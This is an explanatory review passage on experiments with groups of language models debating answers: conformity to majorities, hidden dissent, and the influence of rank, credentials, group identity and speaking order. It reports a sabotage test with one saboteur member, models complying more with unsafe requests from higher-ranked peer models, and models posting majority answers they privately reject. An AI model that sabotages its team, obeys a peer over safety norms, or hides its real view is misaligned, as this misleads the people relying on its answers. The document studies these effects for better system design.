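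The teams were also hard to sabotage. In a separate test, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team fail, while the others had no special information. Performance barely fell at any team size, although each condition had only three runs. The researchers suspect that the teams' habit of compromising, which weakens an expert's influence, also weakens a saboteur's. A simpler explanation may be that models know enough about survival to see that a reversed list is wrong, but not enough to see when an expert's unfamiliar placement is right.

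### What the benchmark figures measure

The most prominent figures in Pappu and colleagues' paper come from five standard benchmarks, on which teams of different models fell short of an ideal score by 6.3% to 41.1%. The ideal assumes that a team picks a correct member on every question where at least one exists, a standard no single member could meet. The losses were calculated from the scores of teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract says they occur even when teams do know.

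The table gives the percentage of correct answers, on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad exam) | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
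| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

Teams without a named expert scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four benchmarks, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. With 100 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about four points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Part of the ideal score in the last column is also unreachable. Four models guessing at random on a four-option question would include a right answer 68% of the time, but they could not work out which guess was right by discussing it.

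Teams with a named expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This isn't good evidence of teamwork either, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. On each question, they named a member who had answered correctly, if there was one. The prompt for SimpleQA also stated that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct". A team that always copied the named member would have matched the ideal.

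The named teams still missed that ideal by 2.3 to 11.5 points, which shows some wasted knowledge. Their relative gap was 24% on Humanity's Last Exam and 4% to 7% elsewhere. For GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, though, the prompt described the member only as "the relative expert on this topic", with no indication of how reliable that label was. The ranking tasks are stronger evidence of wasted expertise, because they compare teams with a real member, and the teams fell far short even when instructed to follow that member.

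On Humanity's Last Exam, a strong model's score was barely higher alone than in discussion with weaker teammates. GPT-5 scored 29.0% alone, while its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15.0%. Voting gave the group 14%, but discussion without a named expert gave 28%. The group must have recovered many right answers that had lost the vote.

On MATH-500, the best member was GPT-4o-mini, and its teammates included two much weaker models. As with the two Mistrals, most of the loss was already there in the vote, and discussion recovered two points. A simultaneous discussion between the same models reached 70% without a named expert, so free conversation may have been a poor way to use that team.

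None of these results shows a mixed group reliably improving on its best member without outside help. Nilayam and colleagues could directly compare the group with its most influential member in five settings. The group's best majority score never exceeded that member's best score, even though other members had right answers that it lacked.

### A model that rarely revised

A stronger model can also err by never giving way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models label 1,000 items of text from finance, law and biomedicine, which human experts had already labelled. Three models labelled each item separately, then read one another's labels and reasons and could revise their own over two rounds. One group consisted of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

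Claude rarely changed its first label, whether that label was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini changed theirs more readily, but they gave up right labels as well as wrong ones. The three models ended up agreeing on nearly every item, so the other two must usually have adopted Claude's label when they disagreed with it. Discussion still produced more accurate labels than a vote on the first labels, but the group would have been more accurate if it had kept the right label whenever any member started with it.

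Tseng and colleagues illustrate Claude's firmness with a dataset in which models identify the function of passages from legal decisions. That firmness looks less justified on this dataset, because Claude working alone scored 46.5%, about the same as Gemini and GPT-4o. Claude had a clearer advantage on two other datasets, one on company filings and one on medical abstracts. Holding firm made more sense on those, but Claude behaved similarly across all five datasets.

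The researchers suggest that Claude was overconfident, or that its reasoning made its labels more persuasive. They tested neither idea, and the second doesn't explain why Claude kept its own labels, only why the other models changed theirs. The reasoning mode itself may contribute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models with reasoning switched on were harder to talk out of a right answer. The persuader's success rate fell by an average of 3.4 points when it sent only its finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. Those models all began with the right answer, so the experiments can't show whether reasoning also makes models more likely to keep a wrong one.

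### Is agreeableness trained into models?

A common explanation for why groups lose right answers is that developers have trained models to be agreeable. Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts them toward answers that people rate highly. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes conformity largely to this training, on the grounds that it discourages dissent. Pappu and colleagues suspect the same cause but say they have not tested it, since they did not compare models with and without this training.

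In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) made that comparison for four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose questions on which both versions of a model gave the right answer a probability above 80%, then added arguments from three other models for a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the version without the extra training switched to the wrong answer at least as often as the finished version. In one condition, Qwen switched 92.0% of the time before the training and 37.9% of the time after it.

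In these models, then, the training is not the main source of the problem and may reduce it. The test was limited, though, because the prompt ended partway through a sentence giving the answer, so the models had to choose a letter without reasoning first. A model trained only to continue text may also repeat an answer it has just read three times for reasons unrelated to agreeableness. Larger models with long training in reasoning could behave differently.

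Wynn and colleagues' payoff prompt did not reduce harmful flips, which fits this result but is weaker evidence because they tested only one instruction.

### The pull of a majority

Majority pressure has the most direct experimental support. Kumarappan and Mujoo varied how many of four peers argued for the wrong answer while the rest argued for the right one. When the peers' messages appeared in the user's turn, the ordinary format, Llama-3.1-8B switched to the wrong answer on 12.75% of questions if three peers supported it and on 80.25% if all four did. When the same messages appeared as the model's own earlier turns, a majority of three out of four misled it on 60.25% of questions.

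Explicitly claiming consensus also had a large effect. Three unnamed arguments for the wrong answer misled Llama on 35.75% of questions. Adding a line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%, even though their agreement was already clear from the arguments. When one of three named peers dissented with the right answer, the rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. This may be why the stronger models in Nilayam and colleagues' groups lost so little, since they always had a copy of themselves present. The peers in this experiment were about as capable as Llama, though, so it doesn't show how a model responds to a unanimous majority of much weaker ones.

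Over several rounds, majorities also tend to become unanimous. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three identical models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. When a group began split two to one and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. That is often sensible, since majorities are right more often than lone dissenters. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the same models reconsidered without seeing one another's responses. Wu and colleagues found that models that began in a correct majority on logic puzzles still had the right answer at the end over 97% of the time.

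A model may go along with the majority in public while still giving a different answer in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separate this from a real change of answer. In each round, they compared the answer a model posted to its group with the answer it gave to a separate query that no other member would see. Three rates then describe the group:

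- c is how often a model that privately disagrees with the visible majority posts the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often, in those cases, its private answer has moved to the majority's as well.
- γ is how much more often visible dissent moves models from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few members are right. According to the researchers' mathematical model, the number of right members is multiplied each round by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. Corrections prompted by open dissent, (1 − c)γ, add to them, while members who adopt the majority's view, ca, are lost. The minority therefore grows only if c is below a critical value:

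c* = γ/(γ + a)

When a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55, so members who are right can persuade the group as long as they hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine models, on tasks where only some members had enough evidence to find the answer alone. Asking members to be honest reduced withholding, while asking them to value cohesion increased it. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its critical value. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers controlled the withholding rate directly. Discussion lost almost all its benefit when they forced every dissenter to post the majority's answer. Making every dissenter speak up helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

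For those three, a rule that protects dissent would change little. Reasoning models in particular often stated their disagreement, but once they posted the majority's answer, their private answer had usually changed too. They were also slow to reconsider when a minority was right. Switching reasoning off made groups more likely to recover from a wrong majority. This matches Claude's behaviour as an annotator. A stubborn model can therefore protect a right answer or block a correction, depending on whether its initial answer is right.

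### How well models judge arguments

A third explanation is that stronger models read weaker peers' arguments but miss the flaws in them. Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless filler persuades almost as well as reasoning, which supports this explanation. They also found that the words the persuaded model's attention mechanism weighted most were mainly conclusions and confident phrases, not the steps of the explanation. Hiding the most heavily weighted words sharply reduced persuasion.

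But other experiments show that an argument's content does matter. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the three named peers' persuasive arguments with nearly nonsensical ones, the share of questions on which Llama switched to the wrong answer fell from 75.75% to 30.25%. Batra and colleagues separated each peer's answer from its reasoning. The odds that Qwen3.5-9B would prefer the peer's answer to its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 when it read only the answer and about 3.7 when it read only the reasoning.

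A model's written response to a peer's argument is a poor record of how it reached its decision. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 65.4% of the responses where Qwen changed its answer during a discussion, this early answer already matched the new one, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer while reconsidering alone. The model may still have weighed the argument as it read, but it wrote much of its explanation after making the choice.

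These experiments show that arguments influence models, but they don't show that models can tell good arguments from bad ones. They also don't test how well a stronger model judges a weaker one's reasoning. A direct test would give the stronger model sound and flawed arguments of equal length from the same weaker model, on questions the stronger model can solve alone and on questions it can't. If it gave way equally often to both kinds of argument, its ability to solve problems would offer little protection against a confident but mistaken model.

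## What models are told about each other: rank, expertise and identity

Models in a group often see one another's job titles, credentials or team names as well as their answers and arguments. Developers add these labels to the prompt, usually so that each model will contribute something different. For example, ChatDev, a system described in *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), casts its models as programmers and a chief technology officer. A label could help a weaker model recognise when to defer if it reflects how accurate the labelled model is, but it could also give influence to a model that is no better than the rest.

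### Seniors and juniors

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Emilio Barkett adapted the experiment with the sergeants for language models. Two models separately rated the sentiment of a film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then read its partner's credentials and rating, and gave a final rating. Barkett told the models in the prompt that taking the partner's view into account was "legitimate and valuable". He counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards the partner's by more than 0.01.

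Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others combined it with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The labels described one model as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", or gave both equal standing. One condition had no labels. The table shows how often each model deferred, out of about 500 reviews per condition.

| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Labels | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
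|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Nano senior, partner junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| A copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Nano senior, partner junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Nano junior, partner senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When both models were copies of the same model, and so equally able, the labels produced a 35-point gap between them. How often the models disagreed can't explain the gap, because both members of a pair face the same disagreements.

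The wording of the labels explains much of the gap, though. In a pilot, Barkett gave the models only credentials and descriptions of expertise, and the junior deferred 6 points more often than the senior, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The final version also stated whose judgement "takes precedence". A model that yields after reading this may be following an instruction, so the 35-point gap is weak evidence of how models respond to a title alone.

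### Does ability outweigh status?

Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status. The main evidence is that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano in 77.9% of trials with equal labels, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its own copy in 44.1%. This comparison changes both the model that defers and its partner. When only the partner changed, GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its copy in 42.5% of trials and to the supposedly weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 75.7%. If ability governed deference, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred less to the weaker model than to its copy.

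A more likely cause is that different models disagree more often than copies of the same model do. Two copies will often give a review the same rating, and then neither can move towards the other. The thesis doesn't report how often the models disagreed, but invented rates can reproduce the observed pattern without any role for ability. If a model moved towards its partner in 80% of disagreements, whoever the partner was, copies that disagreed on 53% of reviews would each defer in 42% of trials, and different models that disagreed on 95% would each defer in 76%.

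It is unclear how GPT-3.5-turbo could have recognised a more capable partner, since it saw only a number and, in most conditions, credentials. Barkett chose the two models based on technical specifications, such as how much text they can process, and did not measure which one rated reviews more accurately.

The evidence that the senior label affected GPT-4.1-nano is much stronger. When it worked with GPT-3.5-turbo, it deferred on 75.7% of reviews with equal labels but only 37.1% as the senior. The published rates rule out a change in the number of disagreements as the cause. A model can defer only where the two ratings differ, and GPT-3.5-turbo deferred on 77.6% of reviews in the senior condition, so the pair must have disagreed on at least that many. GPT-4.1-nano therefore deferred in 37% to 48% of disagreements as the senior, compared with 76% to 97% with equal labels by the same reasoning.

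The junior label had no such clear effect. GPT-4.1-nano deferred to GPT-3.5-turbo about as often when it was labelled the junior as when the two were labelled equals. Both models may already have been changing their answers in nearly every disagreement, which would have left little room for the label to increase deference. Calling GPT-3.5-turbo the senior did not make it keep its answers either. It may be unaffected by such labels, and a test with two copies of it would settle this.

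Whether the senior label did any harm depends on how far the models changed their ratings, which the deference rate doesn't measure. A model can move its rating partway toward its partner's, which it can't do with a multiple-choice answer. If two raters err independently, the best estimate is a weighted average of their ratings, so even the better rater should usually move a little. A senior model that doesn't move loses the information in its partner's rating. On a multiple-choice question with a single weaker peer, however, keeping its own answer would be the correct policy.

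### Authorities that hold firm

Choi, Kwon and colleagues found a similar effect in longer conversations. They used ChatEval, a framework in which models discuss which of two texts is better. A model called "General Public" opened each 12-turn discussion, and a second model replied. The second model had one of nine authority roles, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The researchers deliberately chose a task without definite right answers, so the results measure influence but not whether it made the models' judgments worse.

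They compared the second speaker's first verdict with the General Public's verdicts at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. The table gives the average rise in agreement from turn 1 to turn 4, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates. The two sets of texts are FairEval (80 pairs) and Topical-Chat (60 pairs).

| Second speaker's role | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek-R1, FairEval | DeepSeek-R1, Topical-Chat |
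|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal position (judge, foreman, management) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise (specialist, expert, attorney) | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that expertise and respect carry more influence than formal position. The GPT-4o results fit that conclusion, but the DeepSeek-R1 results show no consistent order among these factors. DeepSeek-R1's two speakers agreed on 78% to 93% of pairs from the start, which left fewer disagreements where an order could appear.

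In a second experiment, the researchers took conversations between two General Public speakers and changed only the second speaker's label. GPT-4o's second speaker agreed with the first speaker's opening verdict on 91% of the FairEval pairs without an authority label, but typically on only 54% to 74% with one. DeepSeek-R1's agreement fell less on FairEval, from 94% to between 80% and 88%, and did not fall on Topical-Chat.

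The label thus seems to affect mainly the model that carries it. A General Public model that speaks second tends to side with whoever spoke first, while one with a title disagrees more often. The General Public speaker gave way whether or not its partner had a title. With DeepSeek-R1 on FairEval, disagreements between two General Public speakers fell from five to one by turn 4, while those between a General Public speaker and a "judge" fell from ten to one. These counts are far too small to compare exactly, but they don't suggest that the General Public speaker yielded only to authority.

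GPT-4o appeared firm partly because it was sometimes undecided. In the free conversations, its authority figures scored the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases, which counts as disagreement with any speaker who preferred one of them. Between turns 1 and 4, the General Public's agreement with these figures fell by more than 30 points when they declared a tie and rose by 29 to 36 points when they took a side. The researchers infer that an authority needs a clear position to have influence. Both changes would also appear if the General Public became more willing to choose a side as the discussion went on.

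### Bosses, subordinates and unsafe requests

More realistic roles produce smaller effects. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) used 14 pairs of occupations, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef, and gave each speaker a short biography. In one test, a speaker tried to change the other's mind, starting with arguments from an existing collection. In another, a speaker asked for something a model should refuse, such as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes. The table shows how often these attempts succeeded.

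| Model | Persuasion by lower-ranked speaker | Persuasion by higher-ranked speaker | Compliance with lower-ranked speaker | Compliance with higher-ranked speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
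| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Higher rank increased both persuasion and compliance in every comparison. Persuasion rose by 1.6 to 6.4 points, which is close to the pilot result for credentials and far below the 35-point gain from stating whose judgement takes precedence. The gains in compliance were also small in absolute terms, but the base rate was low, so GPT-4.1 complied about 60% more often when the request came from a higher-ranked model.

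These figures can't show how much of the gap came from subordinates yielding more, superiors resisting more, or models arguing better when playing a superior. Whenever the persuader ranked higher, the listener ranked lower, and the two also wrote different messages after the opening. The study has no pairs of equal rank for comparison. The results for GPT-4.1-nano and for ChatEval make it plausible that resistance by superiors explains part of the gap.

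Rank mattered less in larger models. The persuasion gap shrank from 6.1 points in Llama 8B to 1.6 in Llama 70B, and from 4.7 in Qwen 7B to 1.8 in Qwen 72B. Mistral's gap fell only from 4.1 to 3.3. Vijjini and colleagues report results for single models, so it is not yet known whether the weaker model in a mixed pair responds more to rank than the stronger one.

The gap probably doesn't come from training on people's preferences, because it was about the same before and after that training in the two models Vijjini and colleagues checked. Vijjini told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that the models "are simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results for majority pressure also pointed to causes earlier in training.

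An instruction to show no authority bias almost eliminated the gap between higher- and lower-ranked speakers in GPT-5, but by making the model nearly impossible to persuade. The persuasion rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6% for lower-ranked speakers and from 18.2% to 1.8% for higher-ranked ones. In a group that answers factual questions, such an instruction could block corrections along with errors. Llama-3.1-8B remained persuadable, and its gap narrowed only from 6.1 to 4.9 points.

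### Credentials for a peer and for an answer

A label that vouches for an answer influences models far more than one that describes the answer's author. *Authority Bias in Language Models* tested eight models on trivia questions they had answered correctly. When told that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer, all but Gemini-3.1-Pro switched to it on 45% to 88% of questions. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a verified source the most, so the strength of the endorsement mattered as well as the presence of a wrong answer.

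A reader who believes an answer is "verified" has good reason to switch to it, since the word means that somebody has checked it. This becomes dangerous in a group of models if a developer attaches the word to a peer's unchecked output. Training a model not to flatter its user may not help. In three of the open models, suppressing the internal activity associated with a source's endorsement reduced agreement with wrong sources by about 65 to 80 points, while suppressing the activity associated with a user's endorsement reduced it much less. The experiment didn't include peer models, whose endorsements may work like a source's or a user's.

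A credential can make models more likely to defer to their peers even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers on questions about science, logic and the relative lengths of lines. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases when the peers had no labels, 19.6% when the peers were labelled "safety-aligned", and 6.2% when the peers were labelled as not safety-aligned.

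Safety training has no obvious bearing on judging the length of a line, so the result resembles the spillover that status characteristics theory predicts. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* asserts that language models lack this spillover, but it could not test for it because its labels described expertise in the task itself. However, a model might treat "safety-aligned" as a sign of honesty, which would make the credential more relevant than it looks.

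Small differences in wording can distort comparisons between sources. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompts said a student "guessed" an answer but other sources "chose" theirs, so a model that followed the student less often might have been responding to the verb. The study therefore compares whole phrasings and doesn't claim to isolate the effect of the source.

### Own group and other group

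Soffer and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test the effect of shared identity. They told each model that it belonged to one of two groups, then labelled all seven peers as members of its own group or of the other. Some groups had no meaning ("Blue" and "Green"), while others separated AI from humans or one family of models from another. The peers always gave the same wrong answer, and models adopted it 13.3% of the time when there were no labels.

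| Basis of the groups | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, a majority from the model's own group was more than twice as influential as one from the other group. The colours produced the largest difference, even though they carry no information about reliability. This supports the prediction that members follow their own kind. The effect of shared group membership was smaller than in the human study the researchers modelled theirs on. In that study, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it came from outside.

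The lower figures for outsiders look like an improvement only because the majority was always wrong. A model that dismisses the other group's answers because of a colour would presumably dismiss right answers too. The experiment included no unanimous majorities that were right, so it can't show how much accuracy would fall.

Identity also changed the effect of a dissenter. When a member of the model's own group gave the right answer, conformity to that group's wrong majority hardly changed, at 16.4%. When the dissenter came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. In the experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo, by contrast, one dissenter nearly eliminated the majority's influence on Llama. In a mixed group, the strongest member may well come from a different family, and its correct objection could make several weaker models of one family more likely to keep their shared wrong answer.

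Most of these effects faded when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%. It was 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, and neither rate differed statistically significantly from the unlabelled one. Dissent from outsiders no longer increased conformity. The colours still had a small effect, at 8.0% against 4.8%. Group labels therefore pose the greatest risk to models that answer directly, which developers may choose because they are cheaper.

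Human identities assigned to models have similar effects. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 personas that differed in gender or race. The models then discussed graduate-level science questions or tried to persuade one another about social issues. The researchers fixed the opening answers in advance and swapped the personas between them, so that neither ability nor the quality of the opening argument could explain any difference between personas.

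They first paired a model that had a persona with one that didn't. Averaged over models and tasks, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 points in how often they persuaded their partner, and the most and least insistent differed by 4.7 points in how often they kept their own answer. Some of each gap is bound to be noise, because the highest of several measured rates would exceed the lowest even if personas made no difference. On the science questions, the gap in trust between genders was 1.3 points for GPT-4o but 10.8 for Gemini-1.5-Pro, which is harder to explain as noise.

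Li and colleagues found that personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, were less trusted and less insistent, which contradicts a simple reading of status characteristics theory. But models conformed more to peers that shared their persona, and this effect persisted in groups of up to six models over several rounds. The evidence that shared identity influences models is therefore more consistent than the evidence that social rank does.

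### What a model's name might do

A developer building a mixed group can label each model with its name. The closest test of this label's effect is a comparison of model families by Soffer and colleagues. They told a model which family it belonged to and labelled its peers as either the same family or GPT models, with the same wrong answers in both cases. The models followed peers labelled as their own family in 16.4% of cases and peers labelled as GPT in 6.9%. If the GPT name carried any prestige, it did not outweigh the effect of sharing a family.

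The prompt also sorted the participants into two camps and described one of them as "like you", so this was not quite a test of names. It also didn't compare names that imply different levels of ability. *Labels, Sources and Routes* used a simpler attribution, and the slight preference it found for a model's own answers, described earlier, was only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

A cleaner experiment would attribute the same answer to a leading model and to a small, old one, in otherwise identical prompts. It would need to include both right and wrong answers. It would also need to ask each model about the names, because a model's training data cannot show how good later models are. An older model may treat the name of a much stronger, newer model as meaningless, or confuse it with something in its training data.

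### What to reveal

The simplest policy is to reveal nothing. Choi, Zhu and Li, whose experiments on hiding the labels "self" and "peer" appear above, explain its effect with a model of how beliefs change. A model begins with some amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, and the amount added depends on who gave the answer. The probability of choosing an answer is its share of the total. When a model disagrees with a peer, this gives:

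P(adopt the peer's answer) − P(keep own answer) = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T

The b terms are the model's existing belief in the two answers, the w terms are the weights it adds because of their sources, and T is its total belief after the update. Without labels, the model can't tell the sources apart, so the weights are equal and only the difference in existing belief remains.

The labels favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task that Choi, Zhu and Li tested. Removing the labels usually reduced harmful adoption by a larger proportion than corrective adoption. With Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, harmful adoption fell by 64.3% and corrective adoption by 14.9%, so the ratio of corrective to harmful adoption (c/h) rose to about 2.4 times its previous value.

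Most of these debates are between identical copies of a model, whose answers should count equally, but a mixed group needs to give its stronger models more weight. In a hypothetical example, two models answer yes-or-no questions with 80% and 60% accuracy and make independent errors. They disagree on 44% of questions, and the stronger model is right in 73% of those disagreements. The table shows their accuracy after one exchange if they choose between the two answers without judging the arguments.

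| What the models know | How they respond to disagreement | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is their own | Each adopts the peer's answer 80% of the time | 64% | 76% |
| Nothing about the sources | Each chooses either answer half the time | 70% | 70% |
| True accuracy of both | Both choose the stronger model's answer | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy figures, but swapped | Both choose the weaker model's answer | 60% | 60% |

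Hiding the sources helps the stronger model and hurts the weaker one, and the average stays at 70%. To improve on that average, the models must either judge the arguments well or know which model is more reliable. Anonymity can help them judge the arguments, as the rise in c/h suggests, but it prevents them from knowing which model is more reliable. It suits groups whose members are about equally accurate, or whose relative accuracy on the task is unknown.

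In principle, a track record is the most useful thing to tell models about each other, because the formula for warranted deference requires one. The record should cover the kind of question the group is answering, with enough questions to establish which model is better. Even an accurate record can fail to help if the models ignore it or apply it too broadly. Evidence about credentials is a poor guide here, since a credential doesn't show how often its holder is right.

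Roles are safest when they describe a job, such as "check the calculations", without mentioning rank. A label like "senior expert" mainly makes a model less likely to change its answer. If one model is clearly more accurate, a senior label may be an easy way to stop it from yielding to a weaker peer, but the label would have to be based on measured accuracy on the task, not the model's price or release date. In a group of equally accurate models, the label gives one of them extra influence for no reason.

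Models can learn little from names and team labels that a track record wouldn't show more directly, and both can cause favouritism between model families. Developers who need to trace an answer to its source can log the names without including them in the prompt.

A developer can test how much influence any label has by taking a sample of questions with known answers and running each disagreement twice, with the same answers and arguments but the label on a different model each time. If the final answer follows the label even when the less accurate model has it, the label has more influence than the arguments, and assigning it to the wrong model will lead to mistakes in the group's answers.

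## Who speaks first

In a sequential discussion, only the first model to speak answers without seeing another model's answer, so the order a developer chooses determines which model's independent view enters the discussion. The other models' independent views may never appear.

### The same group in two orders

The question about the key and the shaft came from an experiment by Xu and colleagues. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and they ran it twice, with the weaker copies speaking first in one run and the stronger model speaking first in the other. They paired each of five weaker models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, with each of two stronger ones, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash. Each of the ten groups answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

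The researchers used an influence share to measure which model prevailed. They kept only the questions on which the two models' solo answers differed and the group's final answer matched one of them. This left about 45% of all questions. The stronger model's influence share is the percentage of these questions on which the group gave that model's solo answer, and the weaker model's share is the rest. The share doesn't depend on which answer was right, so accuracy needs separate columns.

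| Benchmark | Stronger model's share, speaking last | Stronger model's share, speaking first | Group accuracy, stronger last | Group accuracy, stronger first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 63.1% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 53.6% | 74.7% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate, 285 fields) | 45.2% | 81.1% | 49.3% | 54.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 73.3% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
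| All four | 58.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The stronger model had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of group and benchmark, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Accuracy was also higher with this order in 30 combinations, but lower in eight and equal in two. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the less able of the two stronger models, won 48% of its disagreements when it spoke last and 73% when it spoke first, compared with 69% and 87% for Gemini-3-Flash.

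Each side dominated when it spoke first, meaning that it won more disagreements than it was right about. The stronger models were 21 points more accurate alone, and that whole lead must come from questions on which the two sides disagreed. If they disagreed on about 45% of questions, the stronger model was right in at most about 73% of disagreements and the weaker one in at most about 27%. Yet the stronger side won 80% when it spoke first, and the weaker side won 41% when it did. The stronger model's dominance is easier to defend, because a weaker model that knows only the two accuracies should always defer.

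Accuracy rose less than the gain in influence would suggest. If speaking first had won the stronger model an extra 21% of disagreements regardless of who was right, the group's accuracy would have risen by 21% of the model's 21-point lead, or about 4.4 points. It rose by 2.3 points. Speaking order probably decides the disagreements in which the stronger model has less of an advantage, perhaps because it has low confidence in its answer and gives it up more easily.

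Xu and colleagues call the effect a first-speaker bias, but their design can't separate speaking first from facing a majority. A stronger model that speaks last reads two messages that usually agree, while one that speaks first reads none. Having the stronger model speak between the two weaker ones would help separate these causes, but the researchers kept the weaker pair together in both orders. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, had models write their views independently and varied only the order in which the others read them. The later views had more influence. The advantage of speaking first may therefore come from shaping what others write rather than from being read first.

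Speaking order mattered less when the gap in ability was large. According to the researchers' statistical model, speaking first raises the stronger model's share by about 25 points when it is 10 points more accurate than its peers, and by about 14 points when it is 40 points more accurate. They found no such trend for group accuracy.

### Telling the stronger model to resist

The researchers then tried to improve results in the worse order, with the stronger model last, by giving models a personality in the prompt. They told a model with low agreeableness to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. A model with high agreeableness was told to accommodate the others and move towards compromise.

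| Setting | Stronger model's share | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger last, more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Stronger last, weaker pair less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Stronger last, no personality | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Stronger last, weaker pair more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Stronger last, less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Stronger last and less agreeable, weaker pair more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
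| Stronger first, no personality | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Making the stronger model less agreeable recovered about half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and most of the lost accuracy. Making the weaker pair more agreeable as well raised the stronger model's influence further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but made the group less accurate. A weaker model told to be agreeable will give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the stronger model has to resist its peers without suppressing what they can contribute.

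The stronger model's high influence can't be the whole problem, because it had even more influence when it spoke first, and those groups were the most accurate. The weaker models in those groups weren't told to defer, so they could still object when they saw a mistake. The drop from 68.1% to 67.2% may also be partly chance. The study includes no test of this, but if the difference varied across the 40 combinations as much as the study's other comparisons did, the drop would be between 1.3 and 2.3 standard errors.

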